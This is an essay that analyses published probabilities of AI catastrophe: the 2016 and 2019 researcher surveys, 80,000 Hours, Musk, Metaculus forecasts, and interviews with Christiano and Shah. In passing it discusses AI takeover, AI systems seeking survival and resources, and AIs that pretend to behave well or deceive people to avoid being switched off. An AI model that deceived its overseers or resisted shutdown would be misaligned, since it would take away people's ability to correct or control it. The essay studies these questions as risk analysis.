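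Grace thought it notable when scientists guess that a project they know well has a 5% chance of an outcome near human extinction, but she cautioned that the answer "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". Someone who means "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may write 5% without having considered 0.5%. That tenfold difference hardly matters in most of life, but it does for human extinction. A third of the respondents also said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when HLMI might arrive.

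The known framing effects matter most when someone converts the 5% into an unconditional estimate. The date that respondents gave for HLMI implies a 50% chance that it exists within 40 years, so the chance that people build it in that time and that it eventually turns out extremely badly is 2.5% (0.5 × 0.05). Using the 30% probability for the same period instead gives 1.5%. The answers on full automation imply at most a 3% chance that HLMI exists within 50 years, which gives at most 0.15%. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies medians from different people. Even so, the highest of these results from a single survey is about seventeen times the lowest.

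### What respondents thought of the argument for risk

Respondents did not have to justify estimates such as 5% or 0%, so the survey contains no direct record of their reasons. The closest evidence is their response to a passage by Stuart Russell in the questionnaire.

In the passage, Russell worries about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. Like Bostrom, he argues that human values are hard to specify and that a capable system will try to survive and gather resources. He adds that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values if this improves the objective even slightly. For example, a machine that maximises a region's harvest may drain the rivers if its objective doesn't account for them.

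Of those who answered, 70% thought the argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, including 5% who placed it among the most important in the field. Another 19% chose "not an important problem", and 11% said it was not a real problem. Yet 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it more valuable.

Alexander saw a gap between belief and action here. He compared the respondents to people who agree that the poor need necessities more than they themselves need luxuries, but who keep buying luxuries. That may be true of some respondents, but a researcher who expects HLMI in 45 years can consistently think that the problem is real and that nobody can yet do much about it. When asked how much society should prioritise safety research, 48% of respondents said more than it did at the time, and 12% said less.

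The respondents were more doubtful about a fast takeoff, which plays a large part in Bostrom's account and in Barrett and Baum's model. Their median estimate of the chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 50% within thirty years. Half put the chance that the argument for an "intelligence explosion" was broadly correct at 40% or less. The argument is that AI will speed up research, including research on AI, until technology advances more than ten times as fast as before.

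Some respondents also described what they saw as the main misunderstandings behind public fears of AI. Of the 74 who wrote something, 13 said people underestimate how far away general AI is, which was the most common complaint. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control humans or come into conflict with them, and ten said people overrate current systems. Most of these complaints concern timing or present abilities, which don't bear directly on a question that assumes HLMI exists.

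### Who did not reply

Nearly four-fifths of the people contacted never answered the outcome question. If they had all put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the median for everyone contacted would be zero. The survey is informative about researchers in general only if the people who answered resembled the rest.

Grace and colleagues sensibly left risk out of their invitation, which mentioned progress in the field and a payment, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about catastrophe. Some could still have left when they discovered what the survey was about. Grace reports that three quarters of those who agreed to take it reached the outcome question.

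The team also gathered public information on 406 respondents (a count that must include partial responses) and a random sample of 399 non-respondents. The two groups came from similar regions, but non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had been in the field longer (11.1 years against 8.6). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, but the differences are statistically significant and mean that the survey somewhat under-represents senior researchers. Among respondents, neither seniority nor citations predicted when they expected HLMI, which suggests that this under-representation did little to skew the timelines. The paper reports no such test for the outcome question.

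The 2016 survey is still much better evidence of mainstream opinion than the 2012–13 poll, in which most replies came from two conference groups with a special interest in general AI. It covers only machine learning researchers, but Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which AI and robotics experts gave nearly the same dates for HLMI.

### The argument between Etzioni and Dafoe and Russell

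Before the 2016 results were published, *MIT Technology Review* carried a dispute about what polls of experts show. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, objected to Bostrom's use of opinion surveys in *Superintelligence*. In March 2016 Etzioni had arranged his own poll of fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are chosen for a long record of important work.

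AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the poll went to 193 fellows, of whom 80 (41%) replied. Its one question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in September under a headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which covered the answers of 92.5% of respondents.

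Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was among the best-known people warning of the danger. Bostrom also thought that the dates in his own poll gave too little probability to late arrival. Neither man's case depended on superintelligence being close. Dafoe and Russell argued that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change more than 25 years away.

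They added that Bostrom had put the relevant question to the 100 most cited authors in AI. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe.

Dafoe and Russell were clearly right on the main point, because an estimate of when superintelligence will arrive is not an estimate of how likely it is to cause harm. Only the 25% who answered "never" gave an answer that rules out the danger Bostrom described. But Dafoe and Russell also read slightly too much into the polls. The 15% figure combines catastrophe with outcomes that are bad on balance, and it comes from just 29 replies. They also suggested that Etzioni could as easily have written that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but a fellow who picks "more than 25 years" from four options has not said that it is certain to happen.

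In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He maintained that claims about AI risk should rest on data and said the media had misrepresented what Bostrom's work implied. His real disagreement seems to have been about urgency. He told Inverse, a technology news site, that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years.

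The survey by Grace and colleagues, which Dafoe worked on, supplied the figures that this argument lacked. Whether few researchers "believe AI is a threat to humanity" depends on how likely the threat must be to count. About 3% of the 2016 respondents thought it was at least as likely as not, while half gave it at least a one-in-twenty chance.

### The 2019 survey

Baobao Zhang and a largely new team repeated the outcome question three years later. They contacted the 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and 20% responded, most of them in September and October 2019. They also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016, and 84 replied. Across both groups, 373 people answered the outcome question.

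The median for "extremely bad" fell from 5% to 2%. The median for "on balance good" rose from 25% to 27%, while "more or less neutral" fell from 20% to 16%. "Extremely good" stayed at 20% and "on balance bad" at 10%.

People tend to answer in round numbers, so when the middle of the group falls between the 2% and 5% answers, a modest number of changed opinions can move the median from one to the other. The drop to 2% therefore doesn't show that researchers had become less than half as worried. The new respondents in 2019 also had a less demanding definition of HLMI, under which machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the 2022 repeat, the median was back at 5%.

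Zhang and colleagues tested for a change by scoring the five outcomes from +2 (extremely good) to −2 (extremely bad) and calculating each person's expected score. The average rose from 0.52 to 0.59, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Among the 68 people whose answers they could compare across both years, the average did not change. This scale is poorly suited to measuring catastrophic risk. It treats human extinction as only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, so small changes in the other probabilities could easily offset a large change in the probability of extinction.

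The timelines were also stable. With answers combined the same way for both years, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people who gave usable forecasts in both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for this change to be statistically significant.

### The milestones by late 2026

No one can check the 5% yet, but the forecast dates for many narrow tasks have passed. The table shows four of these forecasts. The second column gives the paper's combined forecast, and the third gives the median answer from respondents asked for a probability for 2026.

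| Task | 50% chance by | Chance within ten years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 70% | Pluribus beat top players in 2019 |
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2025 | 50% | Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 2020 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 5% | AxiomProver solved 8 of 12 problems by January 2026 |
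| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 5% | OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 |

Zhang and colleagues count the poker and Atari milestones as met. Pluribus, a poker program built by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, arrived close to the forecast date. DeepMind's Agent57 met the Atari milestone about five years before the forecast date of 2025, but that date moved to 2033 when Zhang and colleagues combined the same 2016 answers by a different method.

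The forecasts for mathematics were wrong by decades. The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in North America, with twelve problems so hard that many entrants solve none. According to Lean FRO, which develops the proof-checking language Lean, the AI system AxiomProver solved eight of them during the competition. The very best human entrants may have done better. Within a year, AI was working on far harder problems than any in a student contest.

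On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The next day, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that the company had written out its results in full in Lean, so a computer can check every step. This goes well beyond what a top journal requires of a theorem. The milestone also required a machine to work autonomously and routinely and to come up with the theorems itself, which a solution to one famous problem posed by people can't fully establish. But the respondents had expected even the proofs to take until about 2059.

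Progress on some milestones was slower than the researchers had forecast. Their forecasts implied that about four of the milestones in the 2019 comparison would be met by January 2022, but Zhang and colleagues counted two. Respondents had given a 50% chance that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds within three years. No AI had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2022, possibly because no large laboratory had tried. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* reports a Brier score of 0.21 for the milestone forecasts. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the researchers did only slightly better than someone with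 no information.

A poor record of predicting dates doesn't show that the 5% was too low or too high, because the outcome question didn't mention dates. But a respondent who still gave 5% and now expected HLMI in 2035 instead of 2061 would have to accept a much higher chance of catastrophe by mid-century.

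## Figures given to the public from 2017 to 2019: 80,000 Hours, Elon Musk and Metaculus

Between 2017 and 2019, members of the public were more likely to come across a probability of AI catastrophe in careers advice from 80,000 Hours, in a news story about Elon Musk, or on the forecasting website Metaculus than in the 2016 survey. Few people outside AI research read the survey.

### 80,000 Hours and the range of 1–10%

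80,000 Hours is a British non-profit that advises people on how to do the most good with their careers. It belongs to the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out which causes do the most good for the effort spent. It released its first profile of AI risk in April 2016. The announcement, *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), referred to a "significant chance" of superintelligence this century but gave no probability of disaster.

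In the 2017 80,000 Hours profile, Robert Wiblin put the risk of "a serious catastrophe caused by machine intelligence" within the next 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He named the people 80,000 Hours had consulted, including Bostrom, Tallinn, the machine learning researcher Jan Leike, and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Several of them had also helped to shape the earlier estimates. Wiblin didn't explain how those conversations led to the range, so it is best read as the staff's own judgement after talking to experts.

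Wiblin didn't define "serious catastrophe". 80,000 Hours described the same range as the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe", which suggests that the staff meant to include disasters from which humanity could recover. In one of Wiblin's illustrations, a drug company tells its algorithms to reduce cancer, and they design a popular preventive drug that, some years later, kills everyone who has taken it, before they are old enough to develop the disease. Whether humanity could recover would depend on how many people had taken the drug. The chance of existential catastrophe should therefore be somewhat lower than the chance Wiblin was estimating.

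The top of the range, 10%, is the same as Pamlin and Armstrong's and well below the 33–50% that Armstrong had given aloud in 2014. Some informed people in 2017 were more pessimistic than that. Wiblin had little reason to settle whether the upper limit should be 10% or 30%, because he used the same fire insurance comparison as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, and that argument works even at 1%.

80,000 Hours later raised its estimate. In its 2022 profile, which *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on existential risks from AI* summarises, the staff guessed that the risk of existential catastrophe was around 10% over 100 years. That figure had been the upper limit of the earlier estimate, which covered a broader set of outcomes.

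### Todd's 3% for extinction from all causes

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in the organization's *The case for reducing existential risks*, which first appeared in 2017, that the chance of human extinction from all causes combined in the next century was probably over 3%. Aird lists this lower limit as "probably at or above 3%".

Todd was writing for readers who might think the risk negligible. The researcher Spencer Greenberg had asked users of Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate the chance of human extinction within 50 years, and the median answer was one in 10 million. Answers were higher in three repeats of the survey, where the highest median was one in 100. When a survey left out the time limit, the median rose to 75%, presumably because many people assume that humanity will die out eventually. Todd acknowledged that such answers are very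 unstable. But he pointed out that an asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 5,000 centuries, which by itself makes one in 10 million look too low if such an impact could end civilisation.

He put natural risks together at no more than one in 300 a century, using unpublished work by Ord, and thought it hard to argue that the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war was below 0.3%. Most of the total came from new technology. For AI, he took two figures from the 2016 survey, a 75% chance of HLMI within the century and the 5% median for an "extremely bad" outcome, and multiplied them:

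0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, or about 4%

Todd called the result the chance of "a major AI disaster". It is higher than his 3% for extinction from all causes, and the two figures are consistent only because the 3% was a minimum and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The survey's 5% has no end date, so the bad outcome could also come long after the century in which people build HLMI.

Todd expected biases in both directions. AI researchers make their living from the technology and may play down its dangers, while people who choose to study extinction probably think it more likely than most people do. In later interviews with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a much lower figure for the risk from all causes, and Ord gave a much higher one.

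### Comparing causes by expected benefit

80,000 Hours wanted these numbers so it could compare problems. Its staff scored each problem on scale (how much harm is at stake), neglectedness (how little people already spend on it) and solvability (how much extra work would help). Wiblin gave AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. He justified the scale score with the risk estimate and the neglectedness score with spending of about $10 million a year.

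Todd showed how such figures can lead to a cost per life saved. He assumed that the world would have about 10 billion people by the middle of the century and that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point:

- Expected lives saved: 0.01 × 10 billion = 100 million
- Cost per life: $100 billion ÷ 100 million = $1,000

For comparison, he put the cost of saving a life through the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that evaluators had selected for its effectiveness, at $7,500. He left out future generations, whom he considers the main reason to prevent extinction. Counting them would make the benefit far larger.

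The calculation doesn't use the 3% figure, which matters only as a ceiling because a 3% risk can't fall by more than three percentage points. The answer depends on how much $100 billion would reduce the risk, and Todd supported his figure for that by saying it seemed plausible. He also moved from reducing the risk "by over 1%" to reducing it by one percentage point, which is a different quantity. Taking one hundredth off a 3% risk lowers it by 0.03 percentage points, which would save 3 million lives in expectation at about $33,000 each. The malaria charity would then save more lives per dollar among people alive today.

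Todd cited a more detailed estimate by Greg Lewis of about $300,000 per life, 300 times Todd's own figure. Todd replied that Lewis had assumed an extinction risk of only 1% and had underestimated what the next billion dollars could achieve. If the benefit rises in proportion to the risk, the first objection explains only a factor of three. Replacing 1% with 3% lowers the cost to $100,000 per life, still 13 times that of the malaria charity. The remaining factor of 100 comes from their different estimates of how much money could achieve.

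For AI, Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%, meaning one hundredth of that risk. Suppose that doubling the effort costs an extra $10 million a year for a century, or $1 billion in total, and that the catastrophe would kill 10 billion people. If the risk is 10%, the money saves 10 million lives in expectation, at $100 each. If the risk is 1%, it saves 1 million, at $1,000 each. Both figures are below $7,500, so a range of 1–10% was precise enough for this purpose. But his guess about solvability had to be roughly right, because if doubling the effort removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the cost would be $10,000–100,000 per life.

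Todd acknowledged that his own figure was an informed guess and that the charity's was "far more solid". He also wrote that even a 1% risk of extinction would probably justify much more action than he saw. He and Wiblin were trying to show that the risk was high enough to deserve attention, and their numbers are much better suited to that than to determining whether the risk is 3% or 10%.

### Elon Musk's "five to 10 percent"

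In November 2017 several news sites, repeating a Rolling Stone article, reported that Musk saw only a 5–10% chance of making AI safe. Musk had shown a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, and then told them, as The Independent quotes him, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success [of making AI safe]". A journalist added the words in brackets, and Musk did not define success in that sentence.

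Subtracting Musk's figure from 100% gives the chance of extinction only if every failure to make AI safe kills everyone. Some readers still took the remark as a 90–95% chance of doom, and SiliconANGLE's headline, *Elon Musk warns there's only a small chance artificial intelligence won't kill us all* (2017), is easy to read that way. According to the same article, Musk attributed part of the danger to the small number of companies leading AI development, naming Facebook, Google, Amazon and "arguably" Apple. If one of these companies held extreme power, that could count as a failure even if everybody survived. Musk also gave no date, and didn't make clear whether he assumed people would build superintelligent machines.

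Musk was also speaking to employees of Neuralink. He believed that people would have to merge with machines to survive, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Claims We Only Have a 10 Percent Chance of Making AI Safe*, and Neuralink was his attempt to make that possible. A low chance of making AI safe therefore gave his employees a reason to think their work important. He may well have been sincere, but an estimate that he began with "maybe" in a talk to his staff is poor evidence of a considered probability.

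Musk's later figures were more optimistic. Fortune reported one in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance that AI 'goes bad'* (2024). In a 2025 interview, transcribed in Gigafact's *Elon Musk*, he said the future was 80% or perhaps 90% likely to be "awesome", with about a 10% chance of something like the *Terminator* films. If he meant in 2017 that doom was 90–95% likely, his estimate fell by at least 70 percentage points in seven years, while AI was advancing quickly. He may have changed his mind that much, but it seems more likely that he was giving rough impressions of different things, since "success", "goes bad" and "awesome" don't describe a single outcome and its opposite.

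Musk's 2017 remark shows that he was very worried, but it shouldn't appear in a table beside survey medians as though he had answered the same question.

### The extinction question on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which the site combines into a single prediction. Forecasters earn points for accuracy once the answer is known. One question was whether there would be "zero living humans on planet earth" on 1 January 2100. Aird records that on 3 July 2019 the median forecast was 1% and the mean was 8%.

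As in the surveys, high answers pulled the mean well above the median, and no one could offset them by answering below zero. For example, if 90 out of 100 people say 1% and the other ten say 71%, the median is 1% and the mean is 8%. The actual answers were probably more spread out, but a fairly small minority must have accounted for most of the mean.

The same gap between median and mean appears in Besiroglu's question on whether a global climate disaster would reduce the population by 95% or more. The 188 forecasters gave a median of 1.0% and a mean of 6.6%, so such gaps are evidently not limited to questions about AI or total extinction.

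Whether to use the mean or the median depends on how much one trusts the people who gave high answers. A reader who thinks every forecaster is equally likely to be right would adopt the mean as their own probability. The median is the better guide if many of the high answers were jokes or misreadings, both of which are plausible on a question like this one.

The extinction question covers every cause, so someone who answered 1% could not consistently put extinction by AI above 1%. The 2008 Oxford medians, also for the period up to 2100, were much higher, at 5% for AI and 19% for all causes. Metaculus users are more varied than the people at the Oxford conference, but they too chose which questions to answer.

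### The Ragnarök questions

In October 2018 the forecaster Tamay Besiroglu designed a set of linked questions that separate AI from other causes of catastrophe. Besiroglu (2018), in *Ragnarök Question Series*, first asked whether the human population would fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100. Further questions asked what would cause such a catastrophe, and whether a catastrophe with a given cause would reduce the population by at least 95%. Besiroglu's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2022) counts a fall of at least 95% within 25 years as near-extinction.

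To find the chance of near-extinction from AI, a reader multiplies three forecasts, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened. In September and October 2024, copies of the pages of Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* showed these values:

- A global catastrophe happens by 2100: 30%
- If one happens, AI is the cause: 37%
- If AI is the cause, the catastrophe becomes near-extinction: 65%

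Multiplying the three forecasts gives 0.30 × 0.37 × 0.65 = 0.072, or about 7%. According to Metaculus, the third forecast had dropped to 30% by September 2025, with 309 participants. If the other two had stayed the same, the product would have fallen to 3.3%. Forecasters can revise the third forecast until its question closes at the end of 2099.

Near-extinction differs from the outcomes in the earlier estimates. A 95% fall in today's population would leave about 400 million people, who might rebuild. If they did, the fall would be neither extinction nor, under Ord's definition, an existential catastrophe. A permanent AI dictatorship that killed nobody would not count as near-extinction.

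Multiplying the answers is also less exact than it looks. Different people answer each question, so the 7% may not match any single forecaster's opinion. The third question is especially hard for people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, because they have to imagine what the world would be like if one happened. More than one catastrophe could also happen before 2100, which would make it unclear how to divide the blame between them. A commenter on Besiroglu's post gave the example of a nuclear war in 2030 followed by an engineered pandemic in 2060.

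Metaculus also calculates a second kind of forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records on questions that have already been settled. Besiroglu published the results on two dates:

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100, June 2022 | Catastrophe by 2100, September 2023 | Near-extinction by 2100, June 2022 | Near-extinction by 2100, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 6.16% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
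| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 2.86% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% | 0.07% | 0.07% |

Both AI figures roughly doubled in 15 months. The 2024 figures come from the ordinary community forecast, without the weighting, so the rise from 3.39% in 2023 to 7% in 2024 does not continue this trend.

In September 2023 the weighted forecast implied that 55% of AI catastrophes would become near-extinctions, compared with about 2% of nuclear wars and 5% of biological disasters. Pamlin and Armstrong, and the respondents in Oxford in 2008, had also treated the possible outcomes of AI as mostly either extreme or harmless. Many Metaculus users probably knew the same arguments, so this agreement may come more from shared reading than from independent reasoning.

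### Rewarding accuracy about extinction

Forecasting sites depend on scoring rules that make honesty the best policy. Under the Brier score, where a lower number is better, a person who believes the chance of an event is *q* and answers *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The first term covers the case where the event happens and the second the case where it doesn't. The total is lowest when *p* equals *q*. For someone who believes the chance is 10%, the expected score is 0.09 if they answer 10% and 0.10 if they answer zero.

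If humanity goes extinct, no forecaster will be alive to receive the bad score for failing to predict it. Only the second term affects the forecaster, and it is lowest when *p* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. One Metaculus user half-jokingly recommended the lowest possible probability as the best strategy for the extinction question for this reason. A commenter who quoted the joke under Besiroglu's post thought some forecasters took such reasoning seriously, and warned readers not to defer to Metaculus on long-term questions.

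Others in the discussion doubted that anyone would bother to cheat. One of them guessed that Metaculus had a 6% chance of existing in 2100, that a given user had a 1% chance of being alive, and that a surviving user had perhaps a 15% chance of caring about the points. The product is about one in 10,000, so almost any wish to be accurate should outweigh the temptation to cheat. This is a good reply to the charge of cheating, but the same odds leave almost no reward for answering carefully, since an honest forecaster is no more likely to collect in 2100 than a dishonest one. The temptation to cheat is also still real for questions with earlier deadlines.

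A bet can partly solve the problem if the person who expects extinction is paid first. They receive $100 now and repay a larger sum if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, someone who believes the risk is 50% should be willing to promise up to $200, because they see an even chance of never having to repay it. At 5% the break-even repayment is about $105, and at 1% about $101. Over 80 years, uncertainty about interest rates and about whether the borrower's heirs would pay would outweigh that $4 difference. Such bets can therefore reveal a large disagreement about the next few years, but not the difference between the low figures that most people gave for 2100.

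Metaculus weights forecasters by their past accuracy, so they have a reason to forecast well on questions that will be settled soon, and their records typically cover many hundreds of these. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to extinction, because no forecaster has ever seen an extinction question resolve as "yes". One participant in the discussion defended the site more modestly, arguing that its faults are easy to see because its forecasts are public and numerical, while other sources may have larger faults that nobody can check.

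## The AI Impacts interviews of 2019 with Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah

In August and September 2019, AI Impacts recorded conversations with five people who explained at length why they expected advanced AI to go fairly well. Christiano and Rohin Shah both gave figures near 10%, though they were estimating different things.

Asya Bergal and Robert Long did most of the interviewing. Christiano was then on the safety team at OpenAI. Shah and Adam Gleave were doctoral students at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. The other two interviewees were Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who had written a critical review of *Superintelligence*.

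*Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) describes all five interviewees as relatively optimistic about the safe development of advanced AI. The interviewers chose them for that reason, so their figures don't represent the views of AI safety researchers as a group. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff were well known for their pessimism, took part. Even so, Christiano, Shah and Gleave all worked on AI safety and thought the risk was high enough to justify that work.

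All five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden jump. Bergal also noticed that many of their reasons were about whether developers fix faulty systems or merely patch them, and whether technology advances in many small steps or a few large ones. She said these questions had little to do with technical knowledge of AI, and thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge some of them.

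### Christiano's 10%

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, held on 13 August, Christiano put the problem of aligning AI at "10% doominess", by which he meant that failing to align AI makes the future 10% worse in expectation. He added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." He did say that it was below 50%, and that it would be above 10% if AI came soon. He gave no time horizon, and later warned that all his numbers would be different if the interviewers asked again.

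The 10% covers only part of the danger from AI. Christiano counted cases in which people try to build an AI that does what they want and end up with one that isn't trying to. He left out misuse and most of what people normally worry about. He also left out cases in which a well-behaved AI later builds a badly behaved successor, which MIRI's researchers treated as part of the problem. He thought that would be the responsibility of the first AI, which would be smarter and better informed than the people who built it. His figure for every kind of harm from AI would therefore have been higher, but he didn't give one.

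Christiano also thought that even an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad". If so, the chance of ending up with one must be higher than the loss of expected value. For example, if a takeover by an unaligned AI destroyed two thirds of the future's value on average, a 10% loss would correspond to a 15% chance of takeover (0.15 × 2/3 = 0.1). He said this consideration had little effect on his estimate, so the gap between the two figures was probably smaller than in this example.

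Christiano gave the 10% figure as an aside in a long conversation about other things. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), which announced the interview, lists seven disagreements between Christiano and MIRI but omits the figure. Christiano published more figures in 2021 and 2023.

### The low prior

Christiano began by arguing that very few things can each reduce the future's value by 10%, because otherwise there would be no value left. If ten things each removed a tenth of what remained, about 35% would be left (0.9^10), and if a hundred did, about one part in 38,000 would be left (0.9^100). Before hearing any argument about a particular danger, a person should therefore doubt that it is one of these things. Christiano added a reason for doubt specific to AI, which is that its builders will presumably try to make it do what they want.

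This limits how many such dangers there can be, but gives little indication of which ones they are. The future could keep most of its value despite three or four of them, and a technology that might become smarter than any living person is an obvious candidate. So the prior is a stronger reason for scepticism about a randomly chosen problem than about AI.

Shah summarised the interview in his newsletter about five months later, and a reader there objected to the prior in Christiano's argument. The reader said the argument assumes that the future is worth a lot in expectation, and asked why it couldn't be bleak, with a hundred such dangers ahead.

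Another commenter defended the prior by imagining two kinds of world. Fragile worlds contain a hundred things that each destroy 10% of the value, and robust worlds contain none. Nearly all the expected value is in the robust worlds, so people who want to do good should mostly plan for those. A third participant replied that this shows where the value is, not which worlds are likely. If somebody falls from a 90-storey building, most of the expected value is in the cases where there happens to be a net, but that doesn't make a net likely.

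Both of them have a point, because Christiano is estimating the loss of expected value, which differs from the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose half of all worlds are fragile and half are robust, and AI is one of a hundred dangers in the fragile ones. The average risk from AI is then 5%, but removing it would raise the expected value of the future by only about 0.0003%, since the other 99 dangers would still ruin the fragile worlds. The prior is therefore a reasonable argument for a low loss of expected value, but not for an equally low probability of catastrophe, which is how a reader is likely to understand "10% doominess".

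### Several chances of rescue

Christiano started from a low prior for disaster and asked how far the arguments for it should move him. He took two of them seriously. The first is that people may be unable to tell an AI that is doing the right thing from one that is pretending to. The second is that people may have no good test of what the right thing is, and so no way to train an AI to do it.

He found it less convincing to argue that AI is dangerous because safe AIs are a tiny fraction of possible programs. He noted that the same is true of programs that do your taxes, and people manage to write those. He put the odds that there is a real problem at about two to one.

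Even then, several things could prevent a disaster. Christiano called them "saving throws", after the dice rolls that give a character in a role-playing game a last chance to escape harm:

1. There may be no serious problem.
2. If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying.
3. Researchers may solve it on paper in advance.
4. People may decline to build AIs that would destroy what they value.
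5. An unaligned AI may turn out to be not so bad.

He gave rough numbers for two of these. Odds of two to one that there is a problem leave a one-in-three chance that there isn't, and he thought there was at least a one-in-three chance of a solution on paper. Suppose, for illustration, that coping by trial and error and declining to build dangerous AIs each have a 50% chance of working, and leave out the fifth item. If the four chances are independent, disaster requires all of them to fail:

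2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, or about 11%

This result is close to Christiano's 10%, but only because of the two invented inputs. It would be about 20% if trial and error and restraint each had a one-in-three chance of working, and about 5% if each had a two-in-three chance.

Christiano pointed out that the chances are correlated. An incompetent society is more likely to fail both at solving the problem and at agreeing not to build dangerous machines. Suppose there is an even chance that the relevant institutions are competent. If they are, trial and error and restraint each fail 20% of the time, and if they aren't, each fails 80% of the time. Each still fails 50% of the time on average, but the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 34%, compared with 25% if they were independent. The chance of disaster rises from 11% to about 15%. If the two always failed together, it would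 be 22%.

He also saw an effect in the opposite direction. Multiplying treats each chance as a complete success or a complete failure, but in practice partial successes add up. Some theoretical understanding makes trial and error easier, and a problem that is milder than expected needs less of both. He thought this made the real situation better than the simple product implies, but neither he nor anyone else has had a way to measure this effect against the correlation.

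This is the same arithmetic as the AND gates in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, and it has the same weakness. Adding one more independent 50% chance of rescue halves the answer. The unpacking bias that worried Sandberg and Bostrom can presumably inflate the estimated chance of an escape as well as that of a disaster. Christiano didn't derive his 10% from a calculation like this, so the list is better read as explaining why his estimate wasn't 50% or 90%.

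The list rested on a belief that unsolved problems are usually easier than they look. Christiano had found that clean problems about algorithms tend to be either provably impossible or solvable within years or decades, so he inferred little from nobody having solved alignment yet. By his account, MIRI's researchers inferred much more from this. Shah agreed with Christiano about clean problems but doubted that alignment was one, because nobody could state it formally without relying on intuitive ideas such as "trying to do something", and messy problems may take longer.

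### How much preparation could help

Christiano guessed that if people understood the problem really well in advance, they could cut the 10% loss to 5%. He thought one additional person could easily achieve a thousandth of that reduction, or one part in 20,000 of the future's value, and called this "a good deal". He also spoke of a thousand people working full time for 20 years to halve the risk, so the one in 20,000 seems to be what one person would achieve over a 20-year career.

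The calculation divides the credit equally among researchers, although the first few could well matter more than the last few. Christiano also didn't say how much future safety work the 10% took into account. If he expected the field to grow anyway, the 10% might already include some of the reduction to 5%.

### Shah's 90%

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* records an interview from 6 August, a week before Christiano's. When Bergal asked how likely things were to go well by default, Shah first said 80 to 90%. He worried that 90% was far too confident, given that nobody can predict the future, but then said it still felt more like 90%.

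Shah's main reason for optimism was that he expected a gradual takeoff. AI systems would fail in minor ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers would learn from the minor failures. He pointed to the large amount of research on fairness that followed the discovery that AI systems treat some people unfairly. Developers kept using those systems in the meantime, which he thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. He expected the same weighing to make them stop if extinction were at stake. He didn't expect competition to change this, since a company or country that wiped out humanity would die too.

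Shah believed an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, because they would otherwise switch it off. He strongly expected people to catch an AI in a lesser deception first. Goertzel's "sordid stumble" is a similar idea.

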